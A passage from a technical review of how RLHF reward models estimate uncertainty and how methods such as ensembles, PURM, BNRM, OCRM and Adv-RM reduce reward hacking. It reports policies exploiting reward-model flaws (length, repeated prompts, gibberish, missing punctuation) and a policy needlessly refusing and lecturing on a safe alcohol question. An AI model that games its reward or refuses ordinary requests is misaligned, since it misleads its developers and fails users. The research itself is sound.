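Higher variance raises the loss on a correctly ranked pair and lowers it on a misranked one, so training reduces the variance of answers the model ranks correctly and increases it for answers it ranks wrongly. If similar pairs appear with opposite labels, the variance can stay above zero.

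Comparing one pair of answers gives little information about the variance. If 73% of labellers prefer answer A, their votes fit both a reward gap of 1 with no variance and a gap of about 1.6 with a combined standard deviation of 2. Only consistency with other pairs can distinguish these explanations. If the network ranks nearly all its training pairs correctly, training mostly pushes the variance down.

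### Subtracting uncertainty from the score

The usual way to use the variance is to train the policy on $\mu-\lambda\tau$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a familiar answer has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. With $\lambda=1$, their penalised scores are 2.5 and 2, so the familiar answer ranks higher, as it does for any $\lambda$ above two-thirds. Suppose also that the two answers start out equally likely and the KL penalty has strength $\beta=0.5$. The optimal policy then writes the unfamiliar answer about 7 times as often as the familiar one when $\lambda=0$, and about a third as often when $\lambda=1$.

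The reversal depends on an accurate standard deviation. If the reward model had also assigned the unfamiliar answer a standard deviation of 0.5, that answer would still score one point higher at any $\lambda$.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty from the KL-penalised objective itself. Their pessimistic score is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

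where the average runs over the possible scores of one answer. For a normally distributed score this equals $\mu-\tau^2/(2\beta)$. A weaker KL penalty, which lets the policy move further, therefore calls for more caution. When $\beta$ is very large, the formula gives the mean score, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, it gives the lowest possible score.

### Ensembles and weight averaging

Earlier work measured uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random seeds. The models should give similar scores where the comparisons determine the score, but may extrapolate differently elsewhere. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested two conservative rules for combining the scores. Worst-case optimisation takes the minimum, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of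 the variance from the mean. According to Ono and colleagues, both belong to a set of conservative objectives that reduced reward hacking in gold-model experiments.

Hahami and colleagues' formula contains both rules, since the variance penalty approximates it when the spread in scores is small. The table shows each rule applied to three invented answers scored by five reward models. The penalty is 0.5 times the variance, which corresponds to $\beta=1$.

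| Rule | Scores 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | Five scores of 2.5 | Five scores of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Minimum | −1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Pessimistic formula, $\beta=1$ | 0.58 | 2.5 | 5 |

Every rule except the mean ranks the second answer above the first. But if the third answer is bad and all five models overrate it, none of the rules can detect the error.

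Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but still rewarded spurious features on which all the members agreed. If each member's error has a variance of 1 and the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five members lowers the error variance only to 0.68, and no number of members lowers it below 0.6. The spread between members also understates the error, because it corresponds to a variance of only 0.4. Members with separate pretraining runs should share fewer errors, but they still learn from the same labels.

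Weight averaged reward models (WARM), which Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoid the need to run several models to score each response. The developer fine-tunes several copies of one pretrained network and averages their weights into a single reward model. If the copies differed only in a linear head, the resulting score would exactly equal the average of their scores. For whole networks the match is approximate and depends on the copies staying close to their common starting point. Averaging can cancel errors that arise in only some of the runs, but not errors inherited from the shared pretraining. It also discards the disagreement between copies, which a variance penalty needs.

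### URM and PURM

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024), or URM, predicts a mean and a variance from ratings instead of comparisons. A regression of this kind usually minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}+\log\tau,$$

where $a$ is the annotator's rating. For a given mean, the loss is lowest when $\tau^2$ equals the average squared distance between the ratings and $\mu$. If two annotators give an answer 2 and 4, the best mean is 3 and the best standard deviation is 1. This measures disagreement. To capture ignorance as well, the URM team trained an ensemble of three URMs with different seeds.

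PURM takes a less direct route to a penalty. Sun and colleagues argue that a large standard deviation matters little if an answer's mean is far from everyone else's. They define uncertainty as the average overlap between an answer's score distribution and those of other recent answers. For two answers, the overlap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\tau_1\tau_2}{\tau_1^2+\tau_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(\tau_1^2+\tau_2^2)}\right),$$

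which is 1 for identical distributions and near 0 for distant ones. They multiply the average overlap by 10 and subtract it from the mean.

This penalty favours extreme scores. Suppose nearly all recent answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new answer like them has an overlap of 1 and ends up with a score of −10. An answer with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation has an overlap of 0.14 and ends up with 2.6, so the penalty widens the gap from 4 points to almost 13. Even an answer with a mean of −4 ends up with −5.4, which is higher than the ordinary answer's −10. The distortion shrinks when the means of recent answers are more spread out, but a hacked answer with an unusually high mean still receives a smaller penalty than an ordinary one.

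PURM did best in Sun and colleagues' PPO experiment. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy against 8-billion-parameter reward models, using prompts from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. The ensembles in the experiment had five members, except for one that used several heads on a single network.

| Reward model | Step with the highest win rate | Highest win rate (%) |
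|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss | 640 | 49.1 |
| Ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 896 | 50.3 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 896 | 47.8 |
| Multi-head ensemble | 832 | 40.7 |
| RRM | 576 | 49.2 |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7 |

The five-member ensembles delayed the decline but hardly changed the best result, which fits the earlier finding that ensembles reduce hacking without ending it. PURM's higher win rate is stronger evidence in its favor than its later peak. All the reported steps are multiples of 64, so PURM may have peaked only one checkpoint after the ensembles. A later peak can also come from slower learning, which is hard to rule out because Sun and colleagues plot performance against training steps instead of KL divergence.

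In one example of the decline, the policy trained with the pairwise reward model was asked how much alcohol a person can safely drink per day. It called the question inappropriate and lectured the user, while the PURM policy answered the question.

Two further tests suggest that the gain came from the overlap penalty. PURM without any penalty performed about as well as the pairwise reward model. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the overlap gave a lower win rate and an earlier peak. But it isn't clear that caution about unfamiliar answers explains the gain, given how the overlap treats extreme scores. The penalty also changes the spread of the rewards, which affects how fast a policy learns. Adding the overlap penalty to an ordinary reward model with a fixed standard deviation would show whether the learned variance matters.

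### Bayesian non-negative rewards

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, put uncertainty inside the computation of the score. Their model, BNRM, computes

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{1024}\theta_k\,\Phi_k.$$

The activations $\theta_k$ depend on the answer, and the weights $\Phi_k$ are the same for all answers. Both are random and can't be negative. The training loss is the pairwise loss, averaged over random draws, plus

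$$\eta\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\Phi)\,\|\,p(\Phi)\big)\big],\qquad\eta=10^{-5}.$$

Here $q$ is the learned distribution and $p$ is a fixed prior meant to keep most factors near zero. Like InfoRM's noisy code, this discourages the network from using many features. Duan and colleagues say that the randomness in $\theta$ captures ambiguity in preferences and the randomness in $\Phi$ captures the model's ignorance. But $\Phi$ has the same distribution for every answer, so its contribution to a score's variance grows with the size of the answer's activations, whether or not the training data contained similar answers.

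With Gemma-2B as the base model and 40,000 training pairs from Unified-Feedback, BNRM raised accuracy on similar pairs from 68.8% to 74.2% and the RewardBench average from 64.5 to 72.5. InfoRM reached 71.6% on the similar pairs and 71.2 on RewardBench. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Duan and colleagues list a learning rate for BNRM five times as high as the baselines'. When training started from a strong Skywork reward model, BNRM raised the RewardBench average only from 93.1 to 93.6. The best URM, which also started from a Skywork model, scored 92.9.

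BNRM's scores depended less on length. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. But accuracy rose by only 2.7 points on those pairs, to about 36%, compared with 6.5 points on the easy pairs, to 82.9%. This widened the accuracy gap, so BNRM doesn't seem to rely less on style overall.

Its factors are easier to inspect than an ordinary hidden state. One of the 20 factors with the largest weights responds strongly to needless refusals, such as "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" in reply to a question about blowing up a balloon. Because activations and weights can't be negative, this factor can only add to the score of such a refusal. For a better answer to score higher, other factors must add enough to its score to make up the difference.

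In best-of-n sampling up to n = 405, BNRM's selections had higher gold scores than the pairwise reward model's. With Gemma-2-2B as the base, the pairwise model's selections had the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores of the three methods tested. The gold model is again the one Yang and colleagues used, so it may share the proxies' biases.

The PPO results are weaker than Duan and colleagues claim. They trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama policies and tested them on eight benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and reading comprehension. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over the starting models, but averaging the individual results in the same table gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2. About two-thirds of the first gain comes from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to teach that many facts, so the policy may mainly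 have learned to give answers in the form the test requires. For the second policy, training with the Skywork reward model gave a slightly higher average than training with BNRM.

GPT-4.1 preferred the first policy's answers in 50% of comparisons and the starting model's in 22%. Two human experts judged 50 pairs each and on average preferred the first policy's answers 51% to 31%. These results show that PPO with BNRM improved the policy, but not that BNRM's uncertainty estimates prevented reward hacking, because the policy was compared with the starting model rather than with a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, and the PPO runs didn't subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward.

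### Can the uncertainty estimate recognise unfamiliar answers?

A variance head learns only from the answers in the comparison data. On unfamiliar text, its variance estimate is an extrapolation, like the reward score, and nothing in the loss requires the estimate to be large.

Sun and colleagues found higher uncertainty on mathematics, legal, Chinese and Japanese datasets than on RewardBench's chat questions, but they measured it by the average overlap between answers' score distributions within each dataset. RewardBench's chat pairs contrast good answers with clearly worse ones, so their mean scores are far apart and their distributions overlap little. Legal answers of similar quality would overlap a lot even if the reward model had seen many like them. The same problem affects Sun and colleagues' test with deliberately reversed labels, in which uncertainty peaked when half the labels were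 wrong. An ordinary reward model's score gaps would also shrink towards zero in that case.

A Bayesian linear head ties uncertainty to the training data more directly. It keeps the network's hidden states $\phi$ fixed and computes

$$u=\sqrt{\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\phi},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{pairs}}(\phi_c-\phi_r)(\phi_c-\phi_r)^{\top}.$$

If a hidden state has two features, and 99 training pairs differ by 1 in the first and not at all in the second, then with $\lambda=1$ the diagonal entries of $H$ are 100 and 1. An answer with one unit of the first feature has an uncertainty of 0.1, and an answer with one unit of the second has an uncertainty of 1. The second feature could be legal jargon that the labellers never saw. If the first feature is length and longer answers usually won, the head rewards length, and the low uncertainty lets the policy exploit that reward.

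The formula also includes uncertainty that doesn't affect comparisons between answers. A component that all hidden states share cancels out of every training difference, so training leaves the head's weight on it uncertain, and the formula adds that uncertainty to every answer. Applying the formula to the difference between two answers' hidden states avoids this. Similarly, each member of an ensemble can add its own constant to a prompt's scores, which can inflate the spread between members. *RewardUQ* (2026) recommends the squared-sum penalty to prevent this.

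*RewardUQ*, from ETH Zurich, compares the Bayesian linear head with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to produce varied scores. Each method gives every answer a score interval, and the main measure rewards correct rankings whose intervals don't overlap and penalises wrong ones. No method was best throughout, and the starting network mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the hidden states fixed did much better on a network already trained as a reward model. On RewardBench, the predicted preference probabilities were on average within 0.1 of the observed frequencies.

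A reward model that is well calibrated on a fixed benchmark may be poorly calibrated on an optimised policy's answers. *RewardUQ* excludes reinforcement learning by design and doesn't test variance heads. Sun and colleagues tested PURM's uncertainty only on fixed datasets, and Duan and colleagues report no calibration test for BNRM. A direct test would compare the predicted standard deviation with the actual error, measured against a gold model, at several KL divergences. If the typical error tripled during training while the predicted standard deviation stayed the same, the uncertainty penalty would be too weak on answers where the policy had found errors in the reward model.

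*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports better calibration and less reward hacking with conformal prediction, which sets the width of each interval from the errors on a held-out set. If 90% of held-out errors are below 1.5, an interval extending 1.5 on either side of the predicted score should contain about 90% of new scores. This coverage is guaranteed only if new answers come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, which stops being true during policy training unless the developer keeps collecting fresh labels. The method also gives unreliable scores less influence on GRPO's updates.

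Ono and colleagues do without a calibrated uncertainty estimate. For each answer in a group, they compute how far the reward head's weights would have to move before the answer's score crossed the group average, which would reverse the direction of the policy update. This distance is

$$\frac{|A|}{\lVert\phi-\bar\phi\rVert},$$

where $A$ is the answer's score minus the group average and $\bar\phi$ is the group's average hidden state. An answer one point above average whose hidden state lies 20 units from the group's has a distance of 0.05, and an answer only 0.2 points above average at the same separation has a distance of 0.01. The method gives the second answer less influence on the update. In gold-model tests on summaries and general instructions, it achieved a higher win rate in most settings than several baselines, including a reward model ensemble with a variance penalty. It needs only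 one reward model and none of its training data, but it also can't tell whether that data supports a score.

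## Training on the outputs the policy will produce

Uncertainty estimates are least reliable on answers unlike the comparison data, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards such answers when the reward model overrates them. Developers compute margins, score penalties and auxiliary losses on the original pairs, so these affect the scores of the new answers only indirectly. A more direct approach is to train the reward model on the answers the policy will write. Developers can do this by collecting new human comparisons of those answers, but several methods try to get part of the benefit without them.

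### Reweighting the original comparisons

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a method, OCRM, that reuses the old comparisons. A reward model that can't match every preference favours the pairs that are most common in its training data, so OCRM weights each pair by how much likelier the current policy $\pi$ is to produce it than the starting policy $\pi_0$ was:

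$$\mathcal{L}=-\,w\,\log\sigma(r_c-r_r),\qquad w=\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)\,\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}.$$

The weight doesn't depend on the labels, because people's choice between two given answers doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. The weighted loss, averaged over the starting policy's pairs, equals the ordinary pairwise loss on the current policy's pairs, so a developer needs no new answers or labels.

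In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the pairwise loss with equal numbers of each comparison gives A 0.27, B 0.33 and C 0, although people slightly prefer A to B. Suppose the starting policy writes the three answers equally often, while the current policy writes A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time. A and B are then each 1.35 times as likely as they were under the starting policy, and C is 0.3 times as likely.

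| Pair | People who prefer the first answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 52.5% | 1.82 |
| A and C | 52.5% | 0.41 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.41 |

The reward model trained with the weighted loss scores A at about 0.32 and B at about 0.27, so it ranks them as people do. It fits the comparisons with C less well, but the policy now rarely produces C.

Reweighting has less effect on a network that can fit every training pair with a wide gap. In the linear setting studied by Soudry and colleagues, reweighting, like a fixed margin, doesn't change the direction to which the reward head converges.

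### Unstable weights

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound. If the policy makes every token in a pair of 50-token answers 10% more probable, the pair's weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, while making every token 10% less probable gives a weight of about 0.00003. A few heavily weighted pairs can then determine the fit, and any mistakes in their labels will distort it. The paper's bound on the reward model's excess loss is proportional to the largest weight and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. If the largest weight grew tenfold, a developer would need about a hundred times as many pairs to keep the same guarantee.

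Reweighting also can't supply answers that are missing from the data. The OCRM experiments used 278,496 pairs, and an answer that the starting policy writes once in ten million tries probably appears in none of them. The formula is still defined for such an answer, because a language model gives every text some probability.

The researchers tamed the weights with two standard corrections:

$$\tilde w=\left(\frac{w}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,w}\right)^{\eta},\qquad \alpha=0.9,\quad \eta=0.001.$$

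The fraction can't exceed 10, and the exponent moves every weight towards 1. As printed, the formula turns weights of 14,000 and 0.00003 into 1.002 and 0.99. The reward model in the language experiments therefore trained on almost equally weighted pairs, which makes it doubtful that reweighting caused the improvements.

### OCRM's results

OCRM retrains the reward model with new weights after every 100,000 answers from the policy. It then measures the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the starting one, and resets the optimiser and PPO's value network, which predicts future reward. The table shows how often each policy beat the dataset's reference answers according to a gold model.

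| Task | Policy | Ordinary training | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Instructions | Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The gains on summaries are large, though only the first row averages several random seeds. When GPT-4.1 Nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate for Pythia 1B rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra reward model training increased the running time by about a fifth.

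Much of OCRM's gain seems to come from moving the reference point of the KL penalty. In a single-seed test with Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and full OCRM reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. About two-thirds of the 12-point gain required no change to the reward model. Weakening the KL penalty also helped PPO, but less than OCRM did.

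*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) later tested such reference resets in isolation. Resets raised the win rate on summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% with Pythia 1B, but made no difference with Qwen2.5 1.5B (82.5% and 82.0%). The setups differ, so this is only weak evidence that OCRM's nine-point gain with the Qwen model required retraining the reward model.

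Even then, the weights may not be responsible. A newly trained reward model makes somewhat different errors from the old one, so a policy that had begun to exploit the old errors could stop being rewarded for exploiting them. Retraining with equal weights would test this explanation, but neither of the paper's ablations does. Varying the exponent between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO.

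The clearest support for reweighting comes from a toy problem in which the policy picks a point in a square. The reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too small to be accurate across the whole square. The researchers used the raw weights. Under ordinary training, the true reward improved and then worsened as the reward model lost accuracy. With reweighting, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages.

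### Searching for answers that fool the reward model

Reweighting can only emphasise errors that already appear in the comparisons. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, which trains a separate policy to find new errors. GRM's derivation also involves a policy that exploits the reward model, but GRM never trains one.

The adversarial policy needs some way to tell an overrated answer from a good one. Adv-RM uses a second reward model as the judge. With $r_1$ for the target's score and $r_2$ for the judge's, both put on a common scale, the adversary's reward is

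$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$T(x)$ is the target's average score for the starting policy's answers to the prompt, and the constant $C$ is meant to make the second case always worse than the first. With $\lambda=10$ and a threshold of 0, an answer that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the judge earns 21, while one that scores 3 with both earns −27. The search therefore favors answers that score very low with the judge, even if they score only just above average with the target.

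Bukharin and colleagues keep only answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each with an above-average answer from the starting policy and mark the adversarial answer as rejected, with no human labeling. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch with the ordinary pairwise loss, and attack it again.

The attacks worked on strong public reward models. Human annotators confirmed the error in all the pairs they checked for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% of those for NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model and 79% of those for its 340-billion-parameter model. Simply over-optimising a policy against these models produced confirmed errors only 18% to 24% of the time. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle,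 and the 340-billion-parameter model to text without punctuation.

Retraining on such answers made policy training more stable. In experiments with 8-billion-parameter Llama models and human preference data, policies trained with Adv-RM kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model. RRM, which borrows answers from other prompts, was a strong baseline but less stable. In the gold-model experiment, Adv-RM raised the best score reached during training only slightly and mostly prevented the later decline. RewardBench accuracy hardly changed, at 84.0% compared with 83.3%, so a ranking benchmark would again have missed the benefit. However, Bukharin and colleagues count training steps rather than KL divergence, so the decline may have come later partly because the policy moved away from the starting model more slowly.

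After two rounds of attack, the search no longer found errors, and further training brought little benefit. This shows that the reward model had become robust to this search, but it may still have other errors, because the adversary isn't rewarded for answers that the target and the judge both overrate. The attacks also transferred weakly or not at all between the public reward models, which suggests that different models have different weaknesses. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversarial answers were too similar to one another.

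### Pessimism about unsupported answers

A developer can also lower the scores of answers that the comparisons don't support, without finding out whether those answers are bad. In its general form, a pessimistic objective trains the policy against the least favourable reward function that still fits the data:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\Big\}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

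Here $\mathcal{R}$ contains every reward function whose pairwise loss is close to the minimum. Subtracting the starting policy's average score removes the constant that the pairwise loss leaves undetermined for each prompt. Ensemble penalties approximate this with a few reward models instead of the whole set.

The same caution can go into the reward model's own loss, as a term that pushes down the scores of the current policy's answers and pushes up those of the dataset's answers:

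$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairwise}}+\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}[r(x,y)]\Big).$$

When the reward model is trained to give the policy's answers lower scores, the pairwise loss counteracts this for answers that resemble those in the comparison data. Little counteracts it for other answers, so their scores fall until the policy stops producing them. This can also penalize real improvements, which can differ from the comparison data as much as exploits do. For example, a policy that learned to explain a proof more clearly than any answer in the dataset would lose reward for it.

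The right amount of caution is hard to set. Bukharin and colleagues found that the disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score on the starting policy's answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on adversarial answers. A penalty on disagreement therefore adds mostly noise to the scores of ordinary answers and becomes informative only when the disagreement is large.

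Ono and colleagues implemented two pessimistic methods themselves and tested them in gold-model experiments. AdvPO uses the reward model's training data to work out which reward functions are plausible and optimises the policy against a pessimistic one. BSPO restricts the policy to text that the policy that produced the training data could plausibly have written. The last column of the table shows their own method, which gives an answer less influence if a small change in the reward head could reverse its update. All figures are win rates against reference answers.

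| Task | Policy | Before training | Ordinary training | BSPO | AdvPO | Sign-robust updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
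| Instructions | Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

Pessimism helped most where ordinary training did badly. On instructions, ordinary training made both policies worse, and both pessimistic methods recovered some or all of the loss. Where ordinary training already worked well, pessimism could hurt. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy on summaries, BSPO's win rate was 27 points lower than ordinary training's. Several BSPO and AdvPO results come from a single seed. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings by its win rate on the evaluation prompts, as judged by the gold model, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do.

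### The cost of fresh labels

New comparisons of the policy's own answers show whether people like those answers, which reweighting and pessimism can't do. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* rejects new comparisons as too slow and expensive but doesn't measure the cost, which by a rough calculation depends mostly on how many labels are needed. If one comparison takes two minutes, replacing all 278,496 pairs would take about 9,300 hours of human work at every stage. OCRM's reweighting and retraining take 52 minutes on eight GPUs.

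A developer might need far fewer new labels, though. Adv-RM changed its reward model's behaviour with about 1,000 added pairs, which people could judge in around 33 hours. Its automatic labels also require compute. Two rounds of Adv-RM raised the training total from 224 to 672 GPU hours, mostly to train the adversarial policies. Having people check the adversary's answers would add little to the overall expense and could catch cases where the judge was wrong and the target right. People would also have to compare some ordinary high-scoring answers from the policy to find errors that both reward models share. Neither paper compares its method with fresh human labels at equal cost, so it isn't known how many labels would match either method's benefit.

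Labeling new answers automatically seems to be a poor substitute for collecting new judgments. The OCRM experiments included RLP-SPG, which draws ten answers per prompt from the current policy and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group is big enough, the method labels one of its answers as preferred to an answer from another group, and retrains the reward model on these pairs. Its win rate was lower than ordinary PPO's in three of four settings, for example 72.8% compared with 80.5% for Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries. The most common answer isn't necessarily the best one, and if the policy has already learned an exploit, these labels may reinforce it.

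### Changing the policy's update instead

Two methods from 2026 change how the policy is trained and leave the reward model unchanged. Ackermann and colleagues subtract a multiple of the squared length of the policy's gradient from the training objective. This steers the policy away from sharp peaks, where a small change in an answer would change its score a lot. On instruction following, their 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy won 59.2% of comparisons, against 52.8% with a KL penalty, but two smaller policies gained less than 2 points. Their theory assumes continuous actions instead of text, and they acknowledge that the method could favour a broad region of answers that the reward model overrates by a similar amount. Ono and colleagues weight each answer's update by $1-\epsilon/d$, where $d$ is the update's distance from reversal and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. The weight is negative when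 $d$ is below the threshold, so the method reverses the most fragile updates and shrinks the others. It still needs a KL penalty, because quality collapsed when the penalty was very weak.

Ono and colleagues also compared their method with OCRM, using the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy on summaries.

| Policy update | Original reward model | OCRM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.0 | 57.6 |
| Sign-robust | 60.0 | 62.3 |

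Either change prevents most of the damage, and combining them adds little. The OCRM results come from one seed, so the differences among the three higher figures may be due to chance. The low figure for ordinary training also reflects a late collapse, since the same runs peaked at 55.8%, close to OCRM's final result. All three of OCRM's developers worked on the comparison, so it isn't independent. It also describes OCRM as retraining on the policy's new answers, whereas the original method reweights the old pairs, so the two versions may differ.

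## Scoring through text generation instead of a reward head

Nearly all the reward models so far use a reward head to turn a hidden state into a number. A language model can also score an answer through text generation, using either the probability it assigns to the answer or a judgment it writes about the answer. A model can learn either method from the same comparisons used to train a reward head.

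### The reward model inside a policy

Rafailov and colleagues' exact solution gives the optimal policy for a known reward. Solving it for the reward instead gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so DPO can drop it and apply the pairwise loss to the first term alone. Every policy trained this way is therefore also a reward model, called an implicit reward model. With $\beta=0.1$, raising an answer's score by one point means making the answer $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable.

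Developers sometimes use these scores to label new pairs for further training, so the scores' accuracy on unfamiliar answers matters. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that implicit reward models fit the training data about as well as reward heads do. But in five settings that differed from the training data, their accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

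Contrary to one proposed explanation, an implicit reward model doesn't have to learn to write good answers, which is often harder than recognising them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 2.7. If the starting model writes a correct answer once in a billion tries, the trained model can rank answers perfectly and still write a correct one less than three times in a billion.

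They confirmed this with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point of a network once and returning to the start. An implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, even though it wrote no correct routes itself. A reward head reached 98.0% accuracy on the same task.

### Why wording matters more

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how a training step on one pair changes the scores of other answers. If the hidden states stay fixed, a step of size $\varepsilon$ on a reward head changes the score of another answer, with hidden state $\bar\phi$, by

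$$\varepsilon\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))\;\bar\phi^{\top}(\phi_c-\phi_r).$$

An answer's score rises if its hidden state is more closely aligned with the preferred answer's than with the rejected answer's. Wording affects the score only through the hidden states, so the score of a paraphrase of the preferred answer usually rises too.

For an implicit reward model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the other answer and one from a training answer. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two tokens' contexts by a coefficient. For a token $a$ in the other answer and a token $b$ in the preferred answer, the coefficient is

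$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[a=b]-p_b(a)-p_a(b)+\sum_v p_a(v)\,p_b(v),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise, and $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the model's next-token probabilities in the two contexts.

Suppose "yes" and "sure" are the only possible words and are equally likely in both contexts. If the preferred answer used "yes", the coefficient is 0.5 for another "yes" and −0.5 for "sure". When the contexts are similar, the step raises the score of one answer and lowers the score of another that means the same thing, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and making one word more likely lowers the probability of its synonyms.

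In the simplest case, with one-token answers and fixed hidden states, training an implicit reward model never changes the output weights of tokens missing from the training answers. The score gap between two such tokens therefore stays at zero, and accuracy at ranking them stays at 50%. A reward head can still rank them correctly if their hidden states are informative.

### The same pairs and the same loss

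Razin and colleagues first tested this with short answers that agreed or disagreed with a statement. They wrote four answers of each kind by hand and trained both types of reward model to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the models with reward heads were still 100% accurate, but the implicit reward models were about 2% accurate, which means they almost always ranked disagreement above agreement.

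That experiment used very few distinct answers, which makes it unusually easy for a reward model to rely on particular words. A more realistic experiment used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It added a third type of reward model, which prompts the language model to judge whether the answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. This type was trained on the same pairs but with a different loss. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

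| Test | Reward head | Probability of "Yes" | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 66.0 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 67.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 78.6 | 83.0 |

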